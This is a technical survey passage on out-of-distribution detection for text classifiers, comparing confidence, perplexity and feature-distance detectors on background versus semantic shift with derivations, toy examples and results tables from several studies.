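Background itself has several parts, which can change separately and have different effects. van der Wees, Bisazza and colleagues (2015), in *What's in a Domain?*, built a dataset to separate topic from genre in machine translation. They collected Arabic news articles on five topics, along with readers' comments on the same articles, and had both translated into English by hand. Each article and its comments share a topic but differ in genre. The group then trained a translation system on roughly equal amounts of each genre and scored its output with BLEU, which measures how closely a machine translation matches a human one. Higher scores are better:

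| Topic | News articles | Comments | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culture | 19.2 | 17.6 | 1.6 |
| Economy | 19.9 | 15.9 | 4.0 |
| Health | 19.3 | 17.7 | 1.6 |
| Politics | 21.3 | 13.6 | 7.7 |
| Security | 19.3 | 16.2 | 3.1 |
| All | 19.9 | 16.0 | 3.9 |

The genres differed by 3.9 points overall, while topics differed from each other by only 0.6 points on average with the two genres combined. Van der Wees and colleagues conclude that genre matters much more than topic. But combining the genres hides some of the effect of topic. Politics has the highest score among the articles and the lowest among the comments, so these extremes largely cancel. Among the comments alone, topics differ from each other by about 2 points on average. The effect of genre also depends on topic, and is nearly five times as large for politics as for culture.

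The unknown words had different causes in the two genres. A bilingual annotator found that 78 per cent of the unknown words in the articles were rare but correct, such as names. In the comments, only 10 per cent were rare but correct, and 43 per cent were spelling errors. Dialect made up a quarter of the unknown words in politics, mostly because some of the texts on that topic were about elections in Egypt and used the Egyptian dialect's future tense.

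Ramponi and Plank (2020), in *Neural Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in NLP*, propose replacing the single idea of a domain with a "variety space", a term from Plank's earlier work. In this view, each collection of texts is a sample from one region of a space with many dimensions, some of them unknown. *Low-Resource Adaptation of Neural NLP Models* (2020), a thesis that adopts the idea, lists language, dialect, topic, genre and social factors such as the writer's age among the dimensions. The thesis uses "domain" only for differences in topic, which illustrates how loosely researchers use the word.

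On this view, "background shift" covers a change in any feature of the text that does not bear on the label, so two background shifts may have little in common. For instance, SST-2 differs from IMDB in length, and Yelp differs from IMDB in subject because it reviews businesses.

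## Why detectors respond to one kind of shift and not the other

Under the feature definition, no change in background should affect a classifier's confidence. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* derives this from the independence of background and label, and uses it to explain why maximum softmax probability (MSP) and the perplexity score (PPL) respond to different shifts.

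### How background cancels

By Bayes' rule, the probability of a label $y$ given a text $x$ is proportional to the probability of the text under that label times the frequency of the label. Arora and colleagues then split the text into its background features $\phi_b(x)$ and semantic features $\phi_s(x)$:

$$\begin{aligned}p(y\mid x)&\propto p(x\mid y)\,p(y)\\&=p(\phi_b(x)\mid y)\,p(\phi_s(x)\mid y)\,p(y)\\&\propto p(\phi_s(x)\mid y)\,p(y)\end{aligned}$$

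The last line follows because background features are equally common under every label, so their factor is the same for each label and cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one.

In the earlier example, half of all reviews are positive, and "superb" occurs in 10 per cent of positive reviews and 1 per cent of negative ones. A review containing "superb" is then positive with probability 0.10/0.11, or 0.91. The probability is the same if the review also contains "film", which occurs in 60 per cent of reviews under both labels (0.060/0.066), or "novel", which occurs in 2 per cent under both (0.0020/0.0022). But reviews with "superb" and "novel" are thirty times rarer than reviews with "superb" and "film".

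The probability of the text, $p(x) = p(\phi_s(x))\,p(\phi_b(x))$, depends on both its semantic and background features. MSP uses an estimate of $p(y\mid x)$, and PPL uses an estimate of $p(x)$. If both estimates were perfect, a pure background shift would change PPL but not MSP.

The second line of the derivation requires background and semantic features to be independent among texts with the same label. Arora and colleagues instead assume that they are independent over all texts. In the pizza sentences, the features are not independent among texts with the same label, so negation there can meet every stated condition for a background feature and still affect $p(y\mid x)$.

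### Four points in two dimensions

Suppose a review has only two features, sentiment $s$ and background $b$. Positive reviews centre on the point (1, 0) and negative ones on (−1, 0), both classes are equally common, and each feature has a variance of 1 within each class. The probability that a review is positive is then

$$p(\text{positive}\mid s,b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2s}}$$

and the log-density is

$$\log p(s,b)=-\frac{s^2+b^2}{2}+\log\cosh s+\text{constant}$$

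Only the second formula contains $b$. The table compares an ordinary positive review with three other texts. Its descriptions are only suggestions, since no real text differs from another in exactly one feature.

| Point | Possible text | MSP | Log-density relative to (1, 0) | Squared distance to the nearest class centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | Positive film review | 0.88 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 5) | Positive book review | 0.88 | −12.5 | 25 |
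| (0, 0) | Film review with no opinion | 0.50 | +0.07 | 1 |
| (5, 0) | Film advertisement made up of superlatives | 0.99995 | −8.1 | 16 |

The book review is exactly as easy to classify as the film review, but its density is about 270,000 times lower. The review with no opinion has the lowest possible MSP, but its density is slightly higher than the ordinary review's because it lies between two overlapping classes that both contribute to its density.

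The advertisement is far from both classes, but it is so much closer to the positive one that the classifier labels it positive with almost complete confidence. Low confidence is therefore a sign of semantic novelty only when a text falls between the classes, not when it lies beyond them.

The same pattern appears in whole groups of texts. For an unseen class centred on (0, 0) with the same variance as the others, MSP has an AUROC of about 64 per cent. For one centred on (5, 0), the AUROC is 0.2 per cent, because MSP ranks almost every unseen text as more familiar than the known ones. If both known classes keep their sentiment and move to $b=5$, MSP's AUROC is exactly 50 per cent. Density has an AUROC below 50 per cent for the class at (0, 0) and a high AUROC in the other two cases.

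We can conclude less about the energy score from the derivation. Adding the same amount to every logit raises the energy score but leaves $p(y\mid x)$ unchanged, so the general level of the logits could depend on background even in a perfect classifier. But if the logits are $s$ and $-s$, the energy score does not depend on background, and neither does MSP. The energy score is then 0.69 at (0, 0), 1.13 at both (1, 0) and (1, 5), and 5.00 at (5, 0).

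### The same comparison in 200 dimensions

Arora and colleagues simulated a larger version of this example to compare the two kinds of detector without estimation errors. They drew in-distribution (ID) points from two Gaussian distributions in 200 dimensions and scored them with the true $p(y\mid x)$ and the true $p(x)$.

The semantic shift experiment used 40 semantic dimensions and 160 background ones, and varied how many semantic features the in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) data shared. Each result is an average over 20 random trials at one level of overlap. Confidence-based detection generally did better than density-based detection. Both were near perfect when the ID and OOD data shared no semantic features, and at chance when they shared all of them.

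The background shift experiment moved both clouds by the same amount along every background dimension and varied the split between semantic and background dimensions. Density-based detection improved as the shift grew, but confidence-based detection did not, because the best classifier gives every background dimension a weight of zero.

The paper defines $r$, its measure of semantic shift, as the share of semantic features that the ID and OOD data have in common, but then contradicts this by stating that a larger $r$ indicates a stronger shift. By the formula, $r=1$ means no semantic shift. Both detectors reportedly perform at chance when the features overlap completely, which fits the formula.

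The derivation explains why confidence misses background shift, but not why it should beat density on semantic shift, since $p(x)$ depends on the semantic features too. The reason is that the background dimensions add noise. Take positive texts in which 20 of the 40 semantic features have an average of 0 instead of 1:

| Score | ID average | OOD average | Approximate AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of the positive label | 80 | 40 | 99% |
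| Squared distance from the class centre, all 200 dimensions | 200 | 220 | 75% |
| Squared distance, 40 semantic dimensions only | 40 | 60 | 90% |

The shift adds 20 to the squared distance in both of the last two rows. With all 200 dimensions, the squared distance for ID texts has a standard deviation of about 20, so ordinary variation hides much of the change. Without the background dimensions, the standard deviation is only about 9.

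Losing shared features moves a text's log-odds towards zero, where confidence is low. If the same 20 features had become stronger instead, averaging 2, the log-odds would have averaged 120 and MSP would have ranked the OOD texts as more familiar than the in-distribution ones. The simulation therefore supports using confidence to detect unseen classes only when they lack the features of the known ones.

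### When background predicts the label

Training data often contain background features that correlate with the label, as tabloid style did with sport. The last line of the derivation then fails, because $p(\phi_b(x)\mid y)$ differs between labels and no longer cancels. (When negation reverses the meaning of an adjective, the derivation fails one line earlier.) Density, however, depends on background whether or not independence holds, because $\log p(x)$ always equals $\log p(\phi_s(x))+\log p(\phi_b(x)\mid\phi_s(x))$ by the chain rule.

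Once background predicts the label, MSP does respond to a background shift, but not always by falling. Move the class centres in the two-dimensional example to (1, 0.5) and (−1, −0.5), so that the log-odds of the positive label become $2s+b$. A review at the centre of the positive class now has an MSP of 0.92. Three reviews with unusual backgrounds give quite different results:

| Point | Sentiment of the review | Log-odds | Predicted label | MSP |
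|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 2) | Negative | 0 | Undecided | 0.50 |
| (−1, 5) | Negative | 3 | Positive | 0.95 |
| (1, 5) | Positive | 7 | Positive | 0.999 |

A moderate shift makes the classifier unsure about negative reviews, and a detector could catch that uncertainty, but a larger shift makes the classifier confidently wrong about them. This is the spurious-feature problem that Arora and colleagues blame for MSP's poor results on their challenge sets.

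A trained classifier only estimates $p(y\mid x)$, so it may also depend on background by accident. Suppose background is independent of the label but the classifier's log-odds are $2s+0.2b$. This small error does little harm on film reviews, where $b$ rarely exceeds 2. At $b=5$, the error raises the MSP of a positive review from 0.88 to 0.95 and lowers the MSP of a negative review from 0.88 to 0.73.

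Larger models may learn more background features. When Arora and colleagues replaced a RoBERTa classifier of 110 million parameters with one of 355 million, MSP became much better at telling Yelp's business reviews from IMDB's film reviews, but its results on unseen news categories hardly changed. They speculate that the larger model had learned some background features.

### What distance keeps and fine-tuning removes

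Feature-distance detectors use the classifier's embeddings, so it might seem that they should have the same blind spot as its confidence. The algebra suggests otherwise. For an embedding $z$, a class average $\mu_c$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ common to all classes, half the negative squared Mahalanobis distance is

$$-\tfrac12(z-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c)=\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}z-\tfrac12\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c-\tfrac12 z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z$$

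The last term is the same for every class, so it cancels when a softmax turns these quantities into class probabilities. It remains in the distance. In the two-dimensional example, this term is $-(s^2+b^2)/2$, the only term that contains $b$.

In *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020) tested on images whether the Mahalanobis distance uses information that the classifier does not. The network sorted photographs into ten classes, and the OOD images were house numbers. They ranked the 512 directions of the network's embeddings by how much the training images varied along them.

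| Directions used | Classification accuracy | AUROC of distance from the overall average |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 94.1% | 93.9% |
| The 503 with the least variance | 20.5% | 93.9% |

The nine directions with the most variance were enough for 94.1 per cent classification accuracy. The other 503 were nearly useless for classification but worked as well as all 512 for detecting the house numbers. Training had reduced the information in those 503 directions to small variations, and the Mahalanobis distance recovered it by dividing by the variance.

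More generally, the distance does not change under any invertible linear rescaling of the embeddings. If $z$ becomes $Az$, the averages become $A\mu_c$ and the covariance becomes $A\Sigma A^\top$, and the factors of $A$ cancel. Shrinking the background direction to a hundredth of its size therefore makes no difference. (It does for the nearest-neighbour score, which uses ordinary distance.)

Fine-tuning can therefore make the Mahalanobis distance insensitive to background only by discarding the information or burying it under other variation. Suppose background has a variance of 1 in the training texts and a new text has $b=5$, for a squared distance of 25. Three possible embeddings give different results:

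| Feature in the embedding | Its variance | Displacement | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $b$ | 1 | 5 | 25 |
| $0.1b$ | 0.01 | 0.5 | 25 |
| $0.1b$ plus unrelated variation of variance 1 | 1.01 | 0.5 | about 0.25 |

In the last row, the background is still present but too faint to detect. This also depends on the unrelated variation being missing from the rest of the embedding. If another feature recorded that variation exactly, the distance calculation could subtract it and return the distance to 25.

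Shrinkage can also make a detector less sensitive to background shift. Because small variances are hard to estimate, developers often blend the covariance matrix with a multiple of the identity matrix. Suppose an embedding consists of $0.1b$ and one other feature, with variances of 0.01 and 1. A blend with 10 per cent of their average raises the smaller variance to about 0.06, and the squared distance falls from 25 to about 4.

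Chen and colleagues found signs that fine-tuning a text model removes information useful for detecting background shift. The Mahalanobis score's average AUROC across their background shifts fell from 93.3 per cent with pretrained embeddings to 72.3 per cent with fine-tuned ones. They also saved a RoBERTa model at several stages of training on SST-2's short film-review excerpts, and tested how well the embeddings at each stage could be used to predict a sentence's length and whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. Both predictions became less accurate as training went on, while accuracy on sentiment tended to rise. Detection of IMDB's reviews, which average 230 tokens to SST-2's 19, also got worse.

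These trends only show that the changes happened together. As a further test, Chen and colleagues tried three ways of training that should preserve more of the pretrained features. If loss of those features is the cause, all three should improve detection of background shift. The figures below are FAR95 as Chen and colleagues define it, so lower is better:

| Embeddings | Background shift | Semantic shift |
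|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 29.9 | 70.7 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.0 | 33.9 |
| RecAdam, an optimiser meant to limit forgetting | 78.4 | 33.1 |
| Final layer learns ten times faster | 76.2 | 31.6 |
| Final layer trained first, then the whole model | 60.3 | 41.6 |

All three methods improved the detection of background shift, which supports the explanation. But even the best one performed far worse than the pretrained embeddings, and it made the detection of unseen classes worse. These results don't show whether the information was discarded or is still present but obscured, which would matter to anyone hoping to recover it.

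### Whether detectors answer the wrong question

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object more generally to detectors built on a classifier's outputs or embeddings. A user wants to know whether an input comes from a different distribution. But confidence measures how sure the model is about which known label to give the input, and feature distance measures how far the input's embedding is from those of the training data. Both measures often give the right answer, but Li and colleagues argue that better scores cannot eliminate the cases where they are wrong.

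They object that confidence can be low for ambiguous ID inputs and high for OOD inputs. Many ImageNet photographs are ambiguous because they show objects from several classes. When the group compared only these photographs with images of unseen classes, confidence-based scores had an AUROC of around 60 per cent. As an example of high confidence on OOD inputs, a small network trained on cars and trucks confidently classified many dogs as trucks, much as the advertisement at (5, 0) gets a confident positive label.

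Feature distance can fail because the classifier never learned the features that distinguish the new inputs from its training classes. In one experiment, a network trained to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks reached 95 per cent accuracy. The task didn't require telling cats from dogs, and the network's embeddings of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of cats. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 53.7 per cent.

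Even when the right features are present, the detector may not give them enough weight. Li and colleagues estimated the size of this problem with embeddings from four ImageNet classifiers. They used the OOD images themselves to choose a smaller set of directions for the Mahalanobis distance, which raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. Directions chosen for one OOD dataset worsened detection of others, so a developer cannot choose them in advance.

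Other results confirm that the best directions depend on the OOD data. In Kamoi and Kobayashi's tests, images of house numbers stood out in directions of low variance, so the Mahalanobis distance beat ordinary distance, with an AUROC of 93.9 against 89.3 per cent. For unseen ImageNet classes, however, Li and colleagues found that detection improved steadily as they replaced the covariance matrix with the identity matrix, which gives all directions equal weight.

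*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) offers an explanation for such reversals. If the ID and OOD averages differ mainly along high-variance directions, dividing by the variance gives less weight to those directions and more to directions that contain mostly noise.

The objection also applies to density. Suppose ID and OOD data follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and means of 0 and 2 respectively. Density under the true ID distribution detects the OOD data with an AUROC of about 86 per cent. A model that wrongly places the ID mean far below zero would reach 92 per cent, because it would assign lower density to larger values. A better model of the ID data can therefore be a worse detector. The ratio of the OOD density to the ID density is what matters, as Zhang and Wischik also argued.

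Li and colleagues consider several remedies and find none sufficient:

- *Combining distance with confidence* helped on some datasets, but it can't help where the embeddings overlap.
- *Measuring disagreement among plausible models* becomes less useful as training data accumulate. The models come to agree, although unfamiliar inputs still exist.
- *Training with an extra "unseen" class* worked only for inputs like the examples in that class. With cups and skyscrapers as examples, the network recognised bottles and cans as unseen but not hamsters and mice.
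- *Using larger models* reduced the errors slowly. With the largest, a linear classifier trained to separate ID from OOD embeddings still fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC on unseen ImageNet classes.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from images. In their one test on text, Li and colleagues took a BART language model trained on the sentence pairs in MNLI and set thresholds that accepted 95 per cent of ID pairs. Four confidence-based scores then accepted 95.0 to 95.7 per cent of the pairs in SNLI, which is no better than chance. They accepted 82.6 to 88.4 per cent of pairs in QNLI, a dataset adapted from question answering, according to the paper's table. (The main text gives a figure above 92 per cent.)

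The SNLI result is weak evidence for the general argument. SNLI has the same three labels as MNLI, so Arora and colleagues class it as a background shift, and they predict from their derivation that confidence-based detectors will miss it. Missing SNLI pairs would be a fault only if the user wanted them flagged.

A linear classifier finds only differences that lie in one direction, so it can miss OOD texts that another method would detect from the same embeddings. Suppose half of the OOD reviews in the two-dimensional example have $b=5$ and half have $b=-5$. A linear classifier would do no better than chance, but the Mahalanobis distance would detect nearly all of them. Li and colleagues therefore claim too much when they call the shortfall of their linear classifier an irreducible error that no method based on the same embeddings could avoid.

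The question Li and colleagues prefer cannot be answered until someone specifies the alternative distribution. They come close to conceding this in an appendix, where they describe the meaning of OOD as "ultimately user-defined". Their example is a collection with 1,000 breeds of dog and ten breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common, a model of individual breeds gives each dog breed a hundredth of the probability of a cat breed, so dogs look much more unusual. That difference is irrelevant to a user who wants to detect other species. Every detector therefore relies on a substitute question, and its usefulness in practice depends on whether that question suits the shift the user cares about.

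The argument is also weaker for text because language models are pretrained. The network that confused dogs with cats had learned only what its three classes required, whereas a language model has learned from a wide range of writing before it sees any task labels. Li and colleagues acknowledge that diverse pretraining reduces the problem. In *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) used RoBERTa's embeddings without fine-tuning and separated IMDB from SST-2 with an AUROC of 99.6 per cent, compared with 89.3 per cent after fine-tuning. But pretraining supplies more features without determining which of them should count. On unseen categories of news from the same source, the pretrained embeddings reached only 55.0 per cent, compared with 87.7 per cent after fine-tuning.

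Balachandran's results suggest how much worse a detector performs for lack of OOD examples. With a sentiment classifier trained on SST-2, the best detector came within 1.5 to 6.7 points of a linear classifier trained to recognise the OOD texts, which came from three other datasets. This comparison is approximate, because the linear classifier did not use the same features as every detector. The gap was much larger for newsgroup posts about Macintosh hardware, a topic left out of training on the other newsgroups. When both used the same embeddings, the linear classifier reached an AUROC of 91 per cent and the best detector 57. The embeddings contained much of the information needed to recognise the new topic, but without OOD examples the detectors could not identify which directions contained it.

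## How detector rankings change with the type of shift

According to the derivation, the perplexity score (PPL) should beat maximum softmax probability (MSP) on background shift, and in the simulation MSP does better on semantic shift. Experiments on real text that compare only these two detectors mostly show the same pattern. The ranking is less stable when researchers add feature-distance detectors or build their test sets differently. Most of the experiments used language models released between 2018 and 2020, such as RoBERTa and GPT-2, with 110 to 355 million parameters. Current models are far larger, so the exact rankings are now partly of historical interest.

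### Confidence against perplexity

*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* compares MSP and PPL on 14 pairs of datasets. Arora and colleagues computed MSP with a 110-million-parameter RoBERTa classifier and PPL with a 117-million-parameter GPT-2 model, so neither detector benefited from a much larger model.

Only two of the 14 pairs test semantic shift. For one, the group trained on the five most frequent classes of HuffPost news and used the other 36 as OOD data. For the other, they trained on four of the 14 classes in DBPedia, a collection of texts from Wikipedia, and used the remaining ten as OOD data. The table gives the AUROC in per cent, along with the word-count oracle's result:

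| ID | OOD | PPL | MSP | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, top 5 classes | Other news classes | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.0 |
| DBPedia, 4 classes | Other DBPedia classes | 75.4 | 88.8 | 99.6 |

MSP outperforms PPL on both the news and DBPedia pairs. On the news pair it also beats the oracle, which was meant to estimate the best possible result. But PPL does better than MSP on DBPedia when measured by FAR95, so the DBPedia result depends on the choice of measure.

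The evidence on background shift is broader, covering 12 pairs of datasets. Each of three sentiment datasets (SST-2, IMDB and Yelp) served in turn as the ID data, with the other two as OOD data, and so did each of three inference datasets (SNLI, MNLI and RTE). PPL won on 11 of the 12 pairs, with an average AUROC of 87.9 per cent against 67.4 for MSP. The gap was widest with SST-2 as the ID data and Yelp as the OOD data, at 98.7 per cent for PPL and 57.5 for MSP.

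The exception was MNLI as ID data with RTE as OOD data, where MSP reached 76.5 per cent and PPL 68.0. When the datasets swapped roles, PPL reached 81.4 and MSP 55.5. The paper does not explain the exception, but two causes seem likely. MNLI draws on ten varied sources, so a language model fine-tuned on it has learned to predict many kinds of prose. RTE also merges two of MNLI's three labels, so the shift may be partly semantic.

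A further test on five MNLI genres supports the first explanation. PPL beat MSP on all 20 ordered pairs of genres, averaging an AUROC of 80.2 per cent against 53.2. But with articles from the magazine Slate as the ID data, PPL averaged only 67.2 per cent, compared with 81 to 87 for the other four genres. Slate covers many subjects, which probably makes other genres look less unusual. PPL scored 81.6 per cent when detecting Slate with fiction as the ID data, but only 60.6 when detecting fiction with Slate as the ID data. The difficulty of detecting a background shift therefore depends on which dataset the model learned from, as well as on how the two datasets differ.

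### Increasing one kind of shift at a time

Two datasets usually differ in many ways, so Arora and colleagues also tried to vary each kind of shift separately. For background shift, they added 25 to 200 words of unrelated text to the film-review excerpts in SST-2, using Wikipedia text for the ID examples and online comments for the OOD examples. With longer additions, PPL detected the OOD examples better, while MSP's performance changed less.

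This is the expected direction, but the test is easy for PPL. An SST-2 excerpt has about 20 words, so after 200 words are added, roughly 90% of each example is either encyclopedia text or online comments. The comments come from the toxicity dataset CivilComments and also contain praise and insults, so they may affect the sentiment classifier and are an imperfect example of pure background.

For semantic shift, the group started with the 40 most frequent news classes as ID data and moved ten at a time into the OOD data. MSP improved as more classes moved, but each move also left the classifier with fewer classes to tell apart. An ordinary story may fit several of the 40 news classes, so even ID texts can get a low MSP. With ten classes, the classifier can be more confident about ID texts, and this alone would raise the AUROC.

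The number of classes can have a large effect on detection. In an experiment with a different purpose, reported in *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness* (2023), Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues trained RoBERTa classifiers on three datasets, first with all the classes and then with only two. The OOD texts came from the same general corpus each time. With only two classes, MSP's AUROC rose from 70.2 to 89.7 per cent for patents, from 89.1 to 93.3 for Amazon reviews and from 75.0 to 78.1 for film genres. They suspect that the smaller sets contained fewer ambiguous ID texts. Part of MSP's improvement in the moved-class experiment may have the same cause.

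### Eight pairs and several winners

Chen and colleagues extended the comparison to feature-distance detectors. They tested twelve existing detectors on eight pairs of datasets and averaged the results over five training runs.

Four of the pairs test background shift. Two use SST-2 and IMDB, with each as the ID data in turn, and the other two do the same with tweets and Wikipedia comments (the Jigsaw dataset), both labelled for toxicity. The other four pairs test semantic shift, using unseen classes from the news datasets AGNews and News Category and unknown requests from the dialogue datasets ROSTD and CLINC150.

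The group computed the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores from RoBERTa's embeddings before and after fine-tuning. They also included Zhou and colleagues' model, which adds a *margin loss* to ordinary fine-tuning. This loss pulls together the embeddings of texts with the same label and pushes apart those of texts with different labels until their squared distance exceeds a margin. The margin is the largest squared distance between same-label texts in the current batch.

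| Detector | Background shift | Semantic shift | All eight pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 65.5 | 77.8 | 71.6 |
| PPL | 74.3 | 61.0 | 67.7 |
| Mahalanobis, pretrained | **93.3** | 74.2 | 83.8 |
| Nearest neighbour, pretrained | 92.7 | 78.7 | 85.7 |
| Mahalanobis, fine-tuned | 72.3 | 88.5 | 80.4 |
| Nearest neighbour, fine-tuned | 72.6 | **89.5** | 81.0 |
| Mahalanobis, fine-tuned with margin loss | 85.5 | 87.5 | **86.5** |

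The Mahalanobis score on pretrained embeddings has the highest average AUROC on background shift, while nearest neighbours on fine-tuned embeddings has the highest on semantic shift. The margin-loss model has the highest overall average, so a researcher who tested only one type of shift would not choose it.

The overall result depends on weighting background shift and semantic shift equally. If semantic shift made up less than about 12 per cent of the average, the pretrained Mahalanobis score would rank first. Nearest neighbours on pretrained embeddings, which leads in no column of the table, would rank first between 12 and 45 per cent, the margin-loss model between 45 and 87 per cent, and nearest neighbours on fine-tuned embeddings above that. A developer would need to know how often each kind of shift occurs in practice, which a benchmark with four pairs of each kind does not measure.

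Rankings also differ between pairs in ways that can't be seen from the averages. The pretrained Mahalanobis score has the best average on background shift because it doesn't do badly on any pair, but another detector beats it on three of the four, by 0.2 to 2.2 points.

PPL beats MSP on three of the four background pairs but on only one of the four semantic pairs. With tweets as ID data and Wikipedia comments as OOD data, PPL had an AUROC of 34.6 per cent. The model usually assigned lower perplexity to the Wikipedia comments than to the tweets, even though it was fine-tuned on tweets, probably because abbreviations and usernames make tweets hard to predict. On ROSTD, a semantic pair, PPL had a higher AUROC than MSP (85.1 against 75.4 per cent), but MSP had a much better FAR95, wrongly accepting 51 per cent of the unknown requests compared with 87 per cent for PPL.

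Even the way of reading an embedding from the model affects the ranking. In the main experiment, the group used the embedding of a marker at the start of each text. They later averaged the embeddings of all the tokens in the first and last layers instead. For the pretrained Mahalanobis score, this raised FAR95 on background shift from 29.9 to 36.0 per cent but lowered it on semantic shift from 70.7 to 47.5. The overall average of 41.8 is better than the 44.6 of the margin-loss model and required no training. (The group did not report the margin-loss model with averaged embeddings, which might also have improved.)

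### Combining two sets of embeddings

A developer who leaves out fine-tuning in order to detect background shift gets a less accurate classifier. When Uppaal and colleagues kept a pretrained model fixed and trained only a final classification layer, accuracy reached 61 per cent after 100 passes through the data. When they fine-tuned the whole model, it reached 86 per cent after ten passes.

Chen and colleagues therefore use both versions of the model. Their score, GNOME, combines a text's squared Mahalanobis distance in the pretrained embeddings, $m_{\text{pre}}(x)$, with its squared distance in the fine-tuned ones, $m_{\text{ft}}(x)$:

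$$S_{\text{GNOME}}(x)=-\frac12\left[\frac{m_{\text{pre}}(x)-\mu_{\text{pre}}}{\sigma_{\text{pre}}}+\frac{m_{\text{ft}}(x)-\mu_{\text{ft}}}{\sigma_{\text{ft}}}\right]$$

$\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of each distance on held-out ID texts. Dividing by $\sigma$ stops the distance with the larger numerical range from dominating the score. If a book review's distance is four standard deviations above average in the pretrained embeddings and average in the fine-tuned ones, its score is −2, while film reviews average zero.

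GNOME had an average AUROC of 92.2 per cent on background shift, 86.4 on semantic shift and 89.3 overall. It beat the previous best overall average of 86.5, but it did slightly worse than the best specialised detector on each kind of shift.

A simple calculation explains the pattern. Suppose the two normalised distances are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and a shift raises one by 3 and leaves the other unchanged. The distance that rises has an AUROC of about 98 per cent, and the other has an AUROC of 50 per cent. Their average has an AUROC of about 93 per cent, because the uninformative distance adds noise. By using the average, a developer who doesn't know which kind of shift to expect loses about 5 points compared with the better distance but avoids the risk of relying on one that scores 50 per cent.

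The loss can be larger when both signals are weak. On the unseen classes of News Category, GNOME reached 75.5 per cent, while nearest neighbours on fine-tuned embeddings reached 84.8. The pretrained Mahalanobis score, which makes up half of GNOME's score, reached only 57.5 per cent and was close to noise.

Combining five separately fine-tuned models lowered the Mahalanobis score's average FAR95 only from 57.4 to 55.4 per cent, compared with 36.5 for GNOME, so GNOME's benefit does not come merely from running more than one model. On texts from entirely different tasks, where topic, style and label usually all change, GNOME had an average FAR95 of 13.0 per cent, and the best other detector had 17.9.

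Equal weighting is still a choice about which shifts matter. When the group left out the normalisation, FAR95 fell from 36.1 to 33.3 per cent on semantic shift but rose from 36.9 to 44.0 per cent on background shift. The group suggests that users who know what kind of OOD text to expect could adjust the weights.

### The same datasets in different experiments

Baran and colleagues found much less conflict between the two kinds of shift. They tested eight detectors on fine-tuned RoBERTa classifiers, without changing the classifiers' training. For semantic shift, they trained on newsgroups within one broad category (computing, politics or sport) and used posts from the other two as OOD data. For background shift, they paired SST-2, IMDB and Yelp with one another.

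The table shows each detector's AUROC averaged over the six pairs for each type of shift. GradNorm scores a text by the size of the gradient in the classifier's final layer, and ViM combines the embedding with the logits.

| Detector | Semantic shift | Background shift |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 93.0 | 81.9 |
| Energy | 95.7 | 81.3 |
| GradNorm | 95.2 | 72.2 |
| Nearest neighbour | 96.6 | 92.3 |
| ViM | 98.1 | 91.2 |

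Nearest neighbours and ViM were the two best detectors on both kinds of shift, but the order of the others changed. GradNorm beat MSP by about two points on semantic shift and lost to it by about ten on background shift. The energy score beat MSP on all six semantic pairs but did slightly worse on all six background pairs.

Here, nearest neighbours on fine-tuned embeddings did well on background shift, where Chen and colleagues had found the same kind of detector weak. The groups' results differ widely even for identical detectors and nominally identical datasets:

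| ID and OOD data | Detector | Arora and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Baran and colleagues | Jelenić and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, IMDB | MSP | 66.2 | 67.9 | 83.2 | – |
| IMDB, SST-2 | MSP | 82.6 | 74.1 | 85.3 | – |
| SST-2, Yelp | MSP | 57.5 | – | 75.7 | 54.3 |
| SST-2, IMDB | PPL | 97.9 | 79.7 | – | – |
| SST-2, IMDB | Nearest neighbour | – | 72.0 | 87.2 | – |
| IMDB, SST-2 | Nearest neighbour | – | 86.1 | 97.8 | – |

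The MSP results for SST-2 and Yelp span 21 points, which is more than many of the differences between detectors within a single experiment. Uppaal and colleagues got 86.5 per cent for IMDB and SST-2 with nearest neighbours, close to the result from Chen's group and well below Baran's.

Different versions of SST-2 may partly explain this. Chen's group trained on 6,920 texts and report an average length of 19 tokens, while Baran's group trained on 43,221 texts from a collection averaging 9.5 words. SST-2 has labels for phrases as well as whole sentences, so the larger version probably includes many fragments.

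Training time is a less likely explanation. Baran's group trained for up to 100 passes through the data, stopping when results no longer improved, while Chen's group trained for five. But longer fine-tuning should make distance detectors worse at detecting a change of dataset. In one test by Uppaal and colleagues, the AUROC fell from 95.5 to 91.9 per cent between the first pass and the tenth.

Jelenić and colleagues tested semantic and background shift separately with their own detector, BLOOD. A language model processes a text in layers, each of which turns one embedding into the next. BLOOD measures how strongly the next embedding reacts to tiny changes in the current one, on the hypothesis that training makes this step smoother for familiar texts. If $J_l$ is the matrix of these reactions at layer $l$, the score is the sum of its squared entries:

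$$\phi_l(x)=\lVert J_l\rVert_F^2=\sum_{i,j}(J_l)_{ij}^2$$

A higher value means a less familiar text. For example, a layer that doubles every small change in a two-dimensional embedding scores 8, and one that halves every change scores 0.5. The method needs the model's weights but not its training data, so a developer can use it on a downloaded classifier that someone else trained.

For semantic shift, the group trained on the even-numbered newsgroups and used the odd-numbered ones as OOD data. For background shift, they used SST-2 and Yelp. The results below are AUROCs for RoBERTa and for ELECTRA, another pretrained language model:

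| Model | Shift | BLOOD | MSP | Mahalanobis, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | Semantic | 61.6 | 69.5 | 72.0 |
| RoBERTa | Background | 62.7 | 54.3 | 59.4 |
| ELECTRA | Semantic | 62.5 | 63.2 | 64.2 |
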